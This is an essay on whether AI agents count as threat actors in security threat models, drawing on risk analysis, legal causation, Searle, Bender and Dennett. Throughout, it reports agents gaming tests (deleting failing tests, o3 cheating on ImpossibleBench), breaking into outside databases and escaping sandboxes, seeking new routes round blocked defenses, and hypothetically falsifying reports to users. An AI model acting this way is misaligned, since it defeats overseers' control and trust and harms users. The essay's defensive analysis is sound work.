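In one part of "The Byzantine Generals Problem", the cause of a fault does matter. With signatures that nobody can forge, the generals can cope with any number of traitors, and the paper describes two ways to make them. If the only danger is random malfunction, a processor can sign a message by multiplying it by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by a large number $P$. A broken processor would produce the right signature with a probability of about $1/P$. But anyone who has the number needed to check these signatures can quickly calculate the secret one and forge them, so protection against "malicious intelligence" requires real cryptography. Intelligence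 matters here much more than malice, because a program that kept searching for messages that other processors would accept might find the same shortcut, whatever its makers intended.

### Why a fixed probability of attack misleads

Risk analysts have argued about a similar distinction since the attacks of September 11, 2001. A common formula for terrorism risk multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. Ezell and colleagues defended this method by claiming that estimating such probabilities is not fundamentally different from estimating them for natural hazards. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, can use the defender's plans to decide where to strike.

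In one example, experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. The attacker learns of the ranking and chooses the third, avoiding the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them and the bottom two because they seem unlikely to work. The two attacks that the experts thought most likely now have no chance of happening, because the experts ranked them highest.

Keeping the estimates secret doesn't fully solve the problem. In another example, attack A has a 30% chance of succeeding and attack B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which would reduce the deaths from a successful attack there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which would reduce them to 200,000. If the attacker simply picks the more promising option, B, heavy protection for B saves an expected 540,000 lives and light protection for both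 saves 480,000. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and will switch to A if it won't. Heavy protection for B still saves 540,000, while light protection for both now saves

$$0.6 \times 800{,}000 + 0.4 \times 0.3 \times 800{,}000 = 576{,}000.$$

The best defense has changed, although the initial odds for each attack and the possible damage are the same as before.

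Brown and Cox describe terrorists as reasoning agents who act with purpose, but their calculation requires only something that checks whether B will work and tries A if it won't. A short program could do that. The terrorist in this example differs from the earthquake in being adaptive, and purpose is just the usual explanation for adaptivity in people.

Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, recommends that the defender predict the attacker's best response to each possible defense and then choose a defense with those responses in mind. If $d$ is a defense, $a^*(d)$ the attack that would follow it and $L$ the expected loss, the defender looks for the $d$ that minimizes

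$$L(d, a^*(d)).$$

A hurricane's $a^*$ does not depend on the defender's action $d$, but $a^*$ does depend on $d$ for an AI agent that tries a second forbidden route when the first one is closed.

Some people see no need to replace the older approach. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences, which is compatible with Cox's point if the threat can change with the defenses. Ezell also objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of knowledge they don't have. This is a good answer, but it also applies to their own remedy, since predicting an attacker's best response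 requires some idea of what the attacker knows. The problem is smaller for AI agents, because a defender can run the same agent thousands of times in a copy of the system and see what it does.

### Tracing a course of action to its source

Knowing what a harmful course of action depended on isn't enough to show where it started. Antony Honoré, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* (2005), gives the example of a doctor who fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive. The resulting child grows up and murders someone. The murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake, but it did not start with the doctor. An AI agent's actions likewise depend on its training, its instructions and the power supply.

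A better approach is to vary one thing at a time. If the harmful step disappears when the investigator removes an instruction that called for it, whoever wrote that instruction selected the step. If no instruction called for it, and other models finish the same job without it, the selection probably happened in the model. In ImpossibleBench, for example, o3 often cheated under the same strict instructions that stopped nearly all of GPT-5's cheating, so the instructions alone can't explain o3's behavior.

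The table applies these questions to six cases. The answers describe typical examples, and unusual ones could differ.

| | Where the harmful course was selected | Does it adapt to defenses? |
|---|---|---|
| **Hurricane** | Nowhere | No |
| **Self-spreading worm** | With the person who wrote and released it | Only in ways its author programmed |
| **Guided missile** | With the people who chose the target | It corrects its path but keeps its target |
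| **AI agent hijacked by planted instructions** | With the person who planted them | Often, since the agent may find new routes to the attacker's target |
| **AI agent that breaks in unasked** | In the agent's own run | Often, and tests can measure how much |
| **Human insider acting alone** | With the insider | Yes |

Adaptivity and initiative vary independently. A missile that follows a swerving aircraft adapts very well, but it did not start the attack. In principle, an AI agent could start something harmful and then stop at the first obstacle.

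The answers also depend on how finely one describes the course of action. A worm may pick its next victim at random, so its author didn't choose that computer but did choose to have the worm infect whatever it reached. With a hijacked AI agent, the attacker chooses what to steal and the agent chooses the commands. The choice that made the activity harmful is the important one for naming the threat actor. A defender still needs to know about both the attacker and the agent, because the attacker's interests help predict the target and the agent's abilities help predict the route.

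In some cases, the initiative comes from both the user and the agent. If a user tells an agent to get a file "by any means necessary" and it breaks into a server, the user didn't choose the break-in but plainly invited something like it. Recording both as sources would be more accurate than looking for a single one.

### Does initiative bring intent back in?

The law provides an argument that a threat actor needs genuine goals. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that a free and deliberate act can break the chain of causation between an earlier wrong and a later harm. Suppose someone illegally blocks a footpath, so that a walker has to go along a canal instead. If the walker slips and falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible, but if a passer-by throws the walker in, the passer-by is responsible instead. Saying that a break-in started with an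 AI agent, and not with its user, seems to give the agent the passer-by's role, which the passer-by has because the act was deliberate.

In Honoré's account, a sufficiently abnormal event can break the causal chain, just as a deliberate act can. Michael Moore, in the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, lists freakishly large natural events among the things that end liability in English and American law. A great storm that sweeps a walker away can therefore break the legal chain, but it has no intentions, and it isn't a source of initiative because it selects nothing.

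Moore's conditions for a human act that breaks the legal chain of causation also require more than causal initiative. The person must act voluntarily, without coercion and usually with the intention of causing the harm, and must be a responsible agent, which excludes people who are very young or insane. If an adult leaves matches within reach of a four-year-old, who sets fire to a curtain, the child's act probably wouldn't break the chain, and the adult could be liable. A fire investigator would still report that the child started the fire, because that information would help people prevent another one.

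Lawyers and investigators use causation for different purposes. Honoré distinguishes using it to predict what will happen, to explain what did happen, and to decide how far someone's responsibility extends. Deliberate acts are often the best explanation of an outcome, and Hart and Honoré gave them similar importance in deciding responsibility. Critics doubt that this step is justified. There is even less reason to give deliberate acts that importance in threat models, which are used mainly for prediction.

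The objection succeeds against anyone who uses "the AI started it" as an excuse. Honoré notes that the law recognizes harm done by animals, vehicles and fire, but holds only people and organizations such as companies responsible for it. A dog's owner may have to pay for a bite even if the dog acted entirely on its own initiative.

### Does the thin sense let in too much?

If causal initiative doesn't require a mind, almost anything may seem capable of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in a very broad sense agency is "virtually everywhere", because things act on one another all the time. A threat model that listed every cause of harm as an actor would be useless.

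The requirement of selection excludes most of these causes. Selection should mean that a process in the system settled on one of several courses, using information about the situation, and that nobody had already made that decision. A falling rock has no alternatives. A thermostat that turns on a faulty boiler uses information, but its maker decided in advance what it would do at each temperature. A program that tosses a virtual coin to decide which server to shut down has alternatives, but the toss uses no information about the servers.

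A thermostat and an AI agent differ in how well their makers can predict what they will do, which is a difference of degree. The thermostat's maker could write down its whole rule and see what it implied. The developers of a language model set up its training but can't list what it will do, and they often learn of a harmful course of action only after the model has taken it. One could still say that training settled in advance what the model would do with every possible input, much as the maker settled the thermostat's behavior. The difference would shrink if developers became able to predict their models' behavior in detail.

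Some simple machines will still qualify as sources of causal initiative. A robot vacuum cleaner that plans its own route and drags a lamp off a table by its cord has selected a harmful course in this thin sense. That seems acceptable, because an analyst can grant that the accident started with the vacuum cleaner and still leave it out of the threat model. It can't do much damage, and it won't look for another way to reach the lamp once someone has moved it. An AI agent with a company's passwords could do far more damage, and it might look for another way if its first attempt were blocked.

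## Why do language-model skeptics say these systems cannot be actors?

Skeptics say that language models can't be actors because an actor needs intentions, and a program that has only learned patterns in text has none. They are right to object to many careless claims about what AI agents want. But their argument is a weak reason to leave AI systems out of threat models, because it gives no grounds to expect that the systems will do less harm.

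The argument draws on several writers and has three premises:

1. An actor must have intentions.
2. Intentions require an understanding of the world.
3. A language model learns only which words tend to follow which, so it has no such understanding.

Anyone who accepts all three has to accept that a language model can't be an actor.

### Must an actor have intentions?

Many skeptics relied on the first premise in 2026, after AI agents did harmful things that nobody had asked for and headlines described them as "going rogue". Higgins (2026), in *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, writes that AI cannot "take independent actions". The essay then describes OpenAI agents that failed at their tasks and got into outside databases, including US and Australian government ones, in ways the company hadn't predicted. Higgins stresses that OpenAI apparently hadn't restricted them from doing so. But not preventing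 an action is different from choosing it, and nothing in the essay suggests that anyone at OpenAI chose this one. If "independent" means free of all human influence, AI agents aren't independent, but neither are human employees.

The premise that an actor must have intentions is plausible partly because "actor" has two senses. On Davidson's account, an actor acts for reasons, so the premise is true almost by definition. In security, "actor" often just means the source of harm, and most standards don't require intent. Showing that an AI system has no intentions would therefore exclude it from some threat models but not others.

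Some skeptics, of whom the linguist Emily Bender is the best known, want to change the vocabulary. In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) suggest replacing "goal" with "success condition" and "AI agent" with "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator". They grant that such software can affect the world, since it operates systems that people use to book flights or buy things. A threat model might warn, "An AI agent whose goal is to pass the tests may delete them." The warning would be clumsier but just as useful in the new vocabulary: "A probabilistic, unverified software manipulator whose success condition is a passed test may delete tests."

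Bender and Inie also recommend wording that attributes agency to people, partly because talk of machine agency can hide their interests. They would change "ChatGPT assisted students" to "the students used ChatGPT", which is accurate. The same change doesn't work for the coding session that Zhang reported, where "the user deleted a test with a software manipulator" would be false because the user didn't choose the deletion. Goedecke's *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* (2026) defends human terms on practical grounds, noting that people usefully say what Amazon "wants" without thinking that a company has feelings.

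Other critics object mainly to words such as "rogue". Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) calls the term an unhelpful anthropomorphism, but also counts three major incidents in which agents escaped the closed environments meant to contain them. The consciousness researcher Anil Seth, quoted in Marcus's *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026), agreed that OpenAI's agents "did unexpectedly bad things" but objected to a podcaster's description of them as "civilizations". Oli Buckley, a cybersecurity academic quoted in Bode's *AI Doomsday Bullshit Is Getting Tired*, said that the models "didn't develop their own agenda" but had pursued an objective they were given. Buckley therefore denies that the models set their own goal, but still describes their behavior as goal-directed.

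In *Models Don't Go Rogue*, Salvaggio (2026) gives three reasons for rejecting the word "rogue" for the break-in at Hugging Face: OpenAI had turned off the model's safety mechanisms, set it tasks that no model had ever solved, and left it an indirect route to the internet. These are good reasons to scrutinize OpenAI, but they don't show that the agents lacked intentions, since human staff might also break rules if their employer gave them impossible work and no supervision.

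Salvaggio also points out, more importantly for threat modeling, that a report of "1,200 agents" may describe one model run 1,200 times, though it suggests 1,200 separate minds. Copies of one model are more likely to make the same mistake together, but an analyst who pictures a crowd of conspirators would expect some of them to object or expose the others.

### The Chinese room

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean the way some mental states are about things. A belief that it is raining is about the weather, and an intention to open a door is about the door. If none of a system's states were about anything, it could not intend anything. This is the main support for the second premise. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) gave the best-known argument that running a program is not enough to produce states that are about things.

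Searle's target was a program that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets a burned one, and storms out without paying. A reader asked whether the man ate the hamburger would infer that he didn't, and the program could give the same answer. Some AI researchers concluded that the program literally understood the story.

Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. People outside call the batches a script, a story and some questions, but he doesn't know this. He uses the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, going only by their shapes. With good enough rules, his answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he wouldn't understand a word of the story. Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules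 doesn't understand the story either, because it has nothing that he lacks in the room.

Searle thinks any meaning in a computer's symbols is in the minds of the people who program and use it. He holds that people say a thermostat "perceives" changes in temperature because their tools are extensions of their purposes. This view fits an AI agent that a hacker directs, since the goal is the hacker's. It fits the deleted test less well, because neither the user nor the developer had the purpose that the agent's behavior seemed to serve. A skeptic could answer that a tool can malfunction without acquiring purposes of its own, as when an alarm clock rings at the wrong hour.

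Functionalists reject Searle's conclusion. They hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, whatever the system is made of, so a program with the right organization could have beliefs and intentions. They usually reply that the person in the room is only one part of a system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rules and do all the work mentally. The whole system would then be inside the person, who still wouldn't understand Chinese.

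That answer isn't decisive, because a whole can have an ability that its parts lack. No single neuron understands English, for example, but a person made of neurons can. Memorizing the rules puts the system inside the person without showing that the two have the same abilities. Searle objected that, by this reasoning, a stomach might count as understanding something, because one can describe digestion as information processing. A functionalist would say that digestion has the wrong causal role for understanding, but would then have to explain which role is the right one.

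The size of modern models also makes intuitions about Searle's Chinese room less reliable. A model with 100 billion internal connections needs roughly that many multiplications to produce one word or part of a word. A person doing one per second would take more than 3,000 years. This slowness doesn't refute Searle's argument, but few people can reliably judge what such a process could understand.

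Searle's conclusion is also narrower than many skeptics need. He thought that machines could think, because people are machines that do, and he left open whether materials unlike the brain could produce understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes a 2010 restatement in which running a program is "not by itself sufficient" for intentionality. To show that an AI system has no intentions, a skeptic must also show that computer hardware lacks whatever causal powers brains have, which Searle believed but the Chinese room thought experiment doesn't prove.

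For a threat model, the most important detail of Searle's Chinese room is that it gives perfect answers. If some of the Chinese symbols were payment orders and the room were connected to a bank, the money would move whether or not anyone inside understood the orders. Searle argues that simulated understanding isn't understanding, just as a computer simulation of a fire doesn't burn the neighborhood down. But an agent's commands run on real computers and can delete real files.

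### The octopus and the parrot

The third premise comes from work on language models themselves. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. By form they mean anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation

$$M \subseteq E \times I,$$

where $E$ is the set of expressions in a language and $I$ the set of things people use them to communicate. To understand an expression $e$ is to work out the intent $i$ behind it. A model trained on text alone sees many examples from $E$ and none from $I$.

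They illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and telegraph each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Feeling lonely, it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

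At first the octopus does well, because the islanders mostly chat about their daily lives and a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never seen a rope or a coconut and couldn't pick either out from a row of objects. But B often praised similarly worded messages from A about mangoes and nails, so the octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this reply, but only because A supplies its meaning.

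Finally, an angry bear chases A, who grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't help. Bender and Koller write that this failure would expose the octopus if A survived the attack.

Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect, but Bender and Koller predict that a system that hasn't learned meaning will eventually give bad ones, which makes their view easier to test. When they gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a leading model of 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots can answer the same problem with sensible uses for sticks. Bender and Koller argued that a system couldn't keep giving such answers without learning meaning, because people always have new things to say and it would have to memorize infinitely many responses. Either today's systems produce these answers in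 some other way, or they have learned some meaning.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, applied the same reasoning to larger models such as GPT-3. They describe a language model as stitching together pieces of language according to how likely they are to occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (*stochastic* means governed by chance). They argue that the model's text can't express an intention to communicate, because its training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. The text seems coherent because readers automatically imagine a speaker with beliefs and intentions.

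Their warning about readers still applies to AI agents. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticize AI hype in *The AI Con* (2025). In *Moltbook Is Pure “AI” Hype*, Muldowney, Hanna and Bender (2026) discuss Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post messages and some appeared to have founded a religion. They point out that a person first has to give an agent access to the site. Posts about a new religion are also poor evidence of what an agent is trying to do, because a model trained on human writing can produce sermons and conspiracies on request.

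### Models trained on the results of their actions

Both papers describe the models of their time, which mainly learned to predict text. Bender and Koller limit their argument to systems trained only to predict text. Developers now also train the models behind AI agents with reinforcement learning, so the third premise no longer describes these models accurately.

In another example, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The model never sees what any program does when it runs. They think it would be absurd to expect such a model to work out a program's output, because the training data doesn't contain the necessary information. But they concede that some of the code consists of tests, which pair inputs with correct outputs. They say a system built to recognize and interpret those tests would have "partial grounding",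 meaning some connection between the code and what it does.

Reinforcement learning can provide a more direct connection. When developers run a model's code and reward it for passing hidden tests, the results can change the model even if it doesn't recognize anything as a test. Bender and Koller also accept that language can be about abstract worlds, and their examples, bank accounts and computer file systems, are things that many AI agents work on.

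One of several replies from skeptics follows from Bender and Koller's own account, which holds that a system can learn meaning only to the extent that its training data represents what people intend. A reward for passing tests contains information about which code passes but very little about why a project needs tests. An agent trained this way might understand code quite well but understand its users' wishes poorly. This is a good reply and plausibly explains the deleted test, but it also gives a defender more reason to worry about the agent.

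Searle's answer to a similar objection would apply to tool use. He imagines the room inside a robot, where a camera supplies some of the incoming symbols and some of the outgoing ones move the robot's arms. The person inside still only matches shapes and doesn't know that a robot is moving. Likewise, when an AI agent runs a command, the result reaches the model as more text. This reply is only as strong as the original argument, so it won't persuade a functionalist.

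In *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, Archer and Suhendra (2026) argue that language models are "plot extenders", which continue whatever storyline their input has started. People whose plans keep failing can step back and ask whether the plans make sense. Archer and Suhendra think models can't do this, and that a body, tools or learning from outcomes would not by itself enable them to.

Some test results are hard to reconcile with this view. A stricter instruction nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on some ImpossibleBench problems, so the model could respond to a conflict in its task instead of continuing regardless. Archer and Suhendra could reply that the new instruction started a different plot, but if every behavior counts as extending a plot, no experiment could show that a model had questioned one. Archer and Suhendra also compare models to people who thoughtlessly carry out other people's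 plans, but such people have intentions, and a security team has good reason to worry about them.

Tools also remove the human reader, a safeguard that the older arguments took for granted. A parrot or an octopus does harm through a reader who takes its words seriously. Bender, Gebru and colleagues describe a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after translation software turned his "good morning" into "attack them". Someone had to read the mistranslation and act on it. When an AI agent writes a command, other software carries it out whether or not the agent meant anything by it. Salvaggio recognized part of this difficulty before the break-in, in *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (2026), which calls the industry's turn to agents "a more complex challenge" for critics of language models.

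### Playing a character with goals

In *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds suggest thinking of a chatbot as playing a character. The character can have beliefs and goals even if the model that produces its lines has none.

They explain the idea with the game of 20 questions. A person chooses an object at the start and answers questions about it honestly, while a chatbot may start without choosing one. If a user asks the chatbot to reveal the object at the end and then regenerates that answer, it may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. Similarly, the text of a conversation usually fits many possible characters, and the model can continue as any of them.

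On this view, words such as "wants" are useful as long as they describe the character the model is playing. Role-play can still cause real harm. Shanahan and colleagues observe that someone tricked into sending real money would find little comfort in learning that the model was only playing a swindler. A model playing a character that fears being shut down could do as much damage as one that really feared it, if it had the same access to email and bank accounts.

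On the role-play view, an agent's conduct depends on the character it is playing. A change of setting or instructions could therefore change its conduct sharply, so testers should try many settings and instructions. GPT-5's response to the stricter instructions in ImpossibleBench is consistent with this view. However, reinforcement learning may make the view less useful. If training gives a model the same tendency in every role, the role no longer explains that tendency.

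### The strong claim and the modest one

Skeptics argue that systems built on language models can't have intentions, or more modestly that nobody has shown they do, and sometimes they don't separate the two claims. The Associated Press has taken a position between them in its advice to journalists. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can’t Really ‘Go Rogue’*, the agency warned that AI systems "do not think, feel, want, or understand".

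There is little evidence for the strong claim. It holds only if functionalism is false, or at least if no such system could ever have the right organization. The octopus argument also doesn't cover systems that learn from the results of their actions. The modest claim is much easier to defend. Searle attributes intentions to dogs and apes because their behavior makes no sense otherwise and because they are made of similar stuff to people. The first reason may apply to some AI agents, but none of them is made of similar stuff to people. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have made a related criticism of experiments on scheming by AI systems.

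Whether either claim would keep an AI system out of a threat model depends on how the model defines an actor:

| | If an actor must have intent | If an actor is where harmful action starts, or a system that reliably steers toward harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong claim is true** | Excluded permanently | Not excluded |
| **Only the modest claim is true** | Excluded while analysts insist on proof of intent | Not excluded |

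Analysts don't usually insist on proof of genuine goals, because they already infer human attackers' intent from behavior. A skeptic who distrusts that inference for software can fairly ask the analyst to write "threat source" instead of "threat actor". But to justify deleting the entry, the skeptic would need different evidence, such as records showing that these systems hardly ever do anything harmful that nobody asked for.

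## Is it enough that treating a system as having goals predicts what it does?

It is enough for a threat model. If assuming that an AI system has a goal lets an analyst predict its behavior well, the analyst can plan defenses on that assumption. Whether the system really has the goal is a further question, and philosophers who think machines can have goals disagree about it. Interpretationists hold that a system has a goal if attributing the goal explains and predicts its behavior well. Functionalists also require that internal states with the right causal roles produce the behavior.

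### Three ways to predict a chess computer

The best-known version of interpretationism comes from Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he describes three methods, or "stances", that someone playing against a chess computer could use to predict its next move.

From the *physical stance*, the player would trace the electrical state of the machine to find its next move. That would work in principle but involves far too many variables to be practical. From the *design stance*, the player would ignore the circuits and follow the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. People predict alarm clocks this way without knowing what is inside them. But by 1971, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. That left the *intentional stance*, in which the player assumes that the computer is trying to win and knows where the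 pieces are, works out the best move, and expects the computer to make it.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, an essay reprinted in the book *The Intentional Stance* (1987), breaks the method into steps:

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe. The basic rule is to credit it with the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
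3. Work out what it ought to want, given its situation and purpose.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in light of what it believes.

The predictor starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and assumes less rationality when the system makes mistakes, without ever looking inside it for a belief or a desire. The predictions are usually rough. In a typical chess position, the method leaves perhaps half a dozen plausible moves but eliminates most of the legal ones.

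An analyst could apply the same steps to the coding agent that deleted a failing test. The analyst would infer its beliefs from its record, which contains the task, the files it has opened and any error messages. Its desires are harder to infer, because its developers wanted it to serve the user but may have rewarded it for passing tests. The design stance doesn't help much here, because a defender is mostly interested in the cases where the agent does something its developers didn't intend.

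Dennett also gives an example that helps separate a goal from a habit. A mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food, and then someone moves the bar an inch farther away. If the mouse learned only a series of movements, it will jab its nose into empty air, but if it is after the food, it will take a fifth step. Making the test files read-only, as ImpossibleBench did, is like moving the bar.

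### More than a convenient fiction

In 1971 Dennett wrote that the definition of an intentional system "does not say that Intentional systems really have beliefs and desires", only that attributing them works. By 1981 he held the much stronger view that any system whose behavior this method predicts reliably and extensively is a believer "in the fullest sense of the word". Someone can accept the first claim and reject the second, for example by treating all talk of a machine's beliefs as a useful fiction, as Mallory (2023) does for chatbots in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*.

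Dennett argues against the fiction view by imagining Martians who are so good at physics that they can predict the movement of every particle in a human body. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and correctly predict each movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. Dennett argues that they would still miss an objective fact if they didn't see that countless other movements, by this broker or another, would have had the same effect on the market. Capturing that fact requires talk of orders and intentions.

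The developers of a language model are a little like the Martians. They have every number in the model and can compute its next output by running it. But a defender needs to know that an agent would reach the same result from many different prompts and around many obstacles, and the developers can't learn that from one run, which gives them only one output.

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, gives a more precise test of when a pattern is real. Take a picture made of 900 dots, each black or white, that shows a row of vertical bars. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. The data contain a real pattern if some description is shorter than that, such as "five black bars, with the following exceptions". Dennett doesn't give a formula for the saving, but information theory supplies one. If a fraction $q$ of the dots are wrong at random, an efficient description takes about

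$$L + 900\,H(q), \qquad H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

bits, where $L$ is the length of the description of the bars. With 1% of the dots wrong, listing the exceptions takes about 73 bits. With 25% wrong it takes about 730, which still leaves a small saving, and with 50% wrong it takes all 900. So a pattern can be real and very noisy. "It is trying to get the tests to pass" is likewise a short description that covers many different commands, and the commands it doesn't fit are the noise.

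Dennett argues that such patterns are useful even when the underlying physics is known. His example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbors on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three turns on or stays on, and every other cell is off. This rule is the whole physics of the grid. In principle, one could use moving groups of cells to build a computer that plays chess. By one estimate, such a machine with the added ability to copy itself would take about $10^{13}$ cells and fill a screen three kilometers across. An observer who knew only the rule could predict the next chess move by updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, while one who recognized a chess player could just look for a good move. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work.

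### Block's lookup table

Interpretationism and functionalism both answer the skeptics by allowing a machine to have goals, but a thought experiment by the philosopher Ned Block shows where they differ. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block imagines a judge who types messages to a hidden machine for an hour. Programmers have already listed every possible hour-long conversation in which the machine's half makes sense, perhaps by writing what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Each time the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with everything typed so far, picks one at random and prints its next sentence.

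The machine has a sensible answer to anything the judge could type. But Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

Block was writing about intelligence, but his example also works for goals. Suppose Aunt Bertha wants to sell her house and steers every conversation toward it. Anyone who treats the machine as wanting to sell a house will predict its replies well, so an interpretationist who looks only at behavior must say it has that goal. A functionalist can deny this, because functionalists take a desire to sell to be a state that combines with beliefs to produce plans, and that leads to different plans when the beliefs change. The machine has only a list and a current place in the list, and neither plays that role.

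The obvious reply is that no one could build the machine. Block supposes that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. The number of possible strings is then

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500},$$

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Dennett objected along these lines at a conference in 1978, and proposed that a system counts as intelligent only if it responds sensibly without such an explosion in the amount of searching. Block answered that this concedes the point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. Block seems right about that, so predictive success alone can't be the whole account of what it is to have a mind.

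The disagreement is smaller for real machines, because a system that fits in a data center and copes with new situations can't be looking up every response. Dennett accordingly holds that successfully predicting complex systems from the intentional stance, which treats them as having beliefs and goals, puts "a severe constraint on the internal constitution of a genuine believer". This constraint rules out crude designs but doesn't determine which of the remaining designs a system has. As he wrote in 1971, a successful prediction from the intentional stance can't confirm any particular picture of how the system works.

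A partial lookup table is a more practical worry. An AI model that saw a test's tasks and answers during training could seem to steer toward a solution when it is only repeating what it memorized. Testers can fix this by changing the tasks, because memorized answers won't solve new problems.

### Do thermostats have goals?

If a system has goals whenever treating it as having them predicts what it does, a thermostat seems to want the room to be warm. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block says functionalists have made a similar complaint about behaviorism, the view that mental states are only dispositions to behave. They accuse it of "liberalism", which means ascribing minds to things that have none.

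Dennett accepts the thermostat as a believer but places it at the very bottom of a scale. Its "beliefs" are hardly about temperature, since the same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Suppose it also had a camera that could spot people shivering, the knowledge that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to shop for fuel. With each addition, the device could do fewer other jobs, and it makes more sense to say that its states are about heat and this particular room. Dennett thinks real beliefs don't suddenly appear at any point along the way.

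But Dennett excludes some things from the scale, such as a lectern said to want to stay at the center of the civilized world and to believe it is already there. This description correctly predicts that the lectern won't move, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. Incident reports can contain the same mistake. Saying that an agent deleted a file because it wanted the file gone doesn't help predict anything beyond the deletion already observed.

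*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a stricter test, the "unity condition", under which attributing a goal must tie together facts that would otherwise look unrelated. Saying that an animal wants food passes, because the animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviors. A thermostat fails because one simple mechanism explains everything it does to keep the room warm. OpenAI's models do fairly well, because the methods they used to cheat in ImpossibleBench have little in common except that they all produce a pass. An agent that only ever deleted failing tests would do much worse.

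### Different observers, different goals

The intentional stance may also seem to make a system's goals depend on the observer. An engineer who understands a thermostat doesn't need to say it wants anything, and people also see minds where there are none. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words and turning them into questions. Block recounts that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program in private.

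Dennett replies that people can choose whether to adopt the stance, but that how well it works is objective. For example, users of Weizenbaum's program had a strong impression of an attentive listener, but anyone who relied on that impression to predict the program's answers would soon have been wrong, because it only matched words.

The objection that two attributions can work equally well is harder to answer. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who interpret Ella's beliefs and desires differently. Suppose each predicts 100 of her choices between two options. They agree on 90 and are right about all of them. They disagree on the other ten, and each is right about five. Both score 95%, and if nothing shows in advance who will be right next, neither can improve by learning from the other. The philosopher Donald Davidson compared such cases to measuring one temperature in Fahrenheit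 and Celsius. Dennett thinks the difference is more serious than that, because Brown and Jones make different predictions. He concludes that there may be no further fact about which of them has found Ella's real beliefs.

A functionalist would want to look inside Ella before accepting that. A defender has a more pressing problem, because the ten disputed cases may be the ones that matter. Suppose we could attribute either of two goals to a coding agent, getting the tests to pass or making the user think the job is done. Both goals would lead to the same behavior in most sessions, but only the second would give the agent a reason to falsify a report that only the user will read. An attribution that is right 95% of the time could still be wrong in every session where the agent writes such a report. The defender should therefore test the agent in situations where the two goals would lead to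 different behavior, and plan for both if the tests don't show which attribution is right.

### Must a goal be a state inside the system?

According to Dennett, the philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs and desires are real only if they match structures in the brain, something like sentences in a "language of thought". On that view, a pattern in a system's behavior shows that the system has goals only if a similar pattern inside it produces that behavior.

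Dennett separates the claim that there is a pattern in people's behavior from the claim that there is a matching pattern in their brains. He considers the first beyond serious doubt and the second a good empirical hypothesis that might be false. He expected some loose version of the second to be correct, because it's hard to see how else a finite brain could handle so many new situations. But behavior can follow a pattern that isn't explicitly represented in the brain, just as birds' wings follow the principles of aerodynamics without those principles being written anywhere in the bird.

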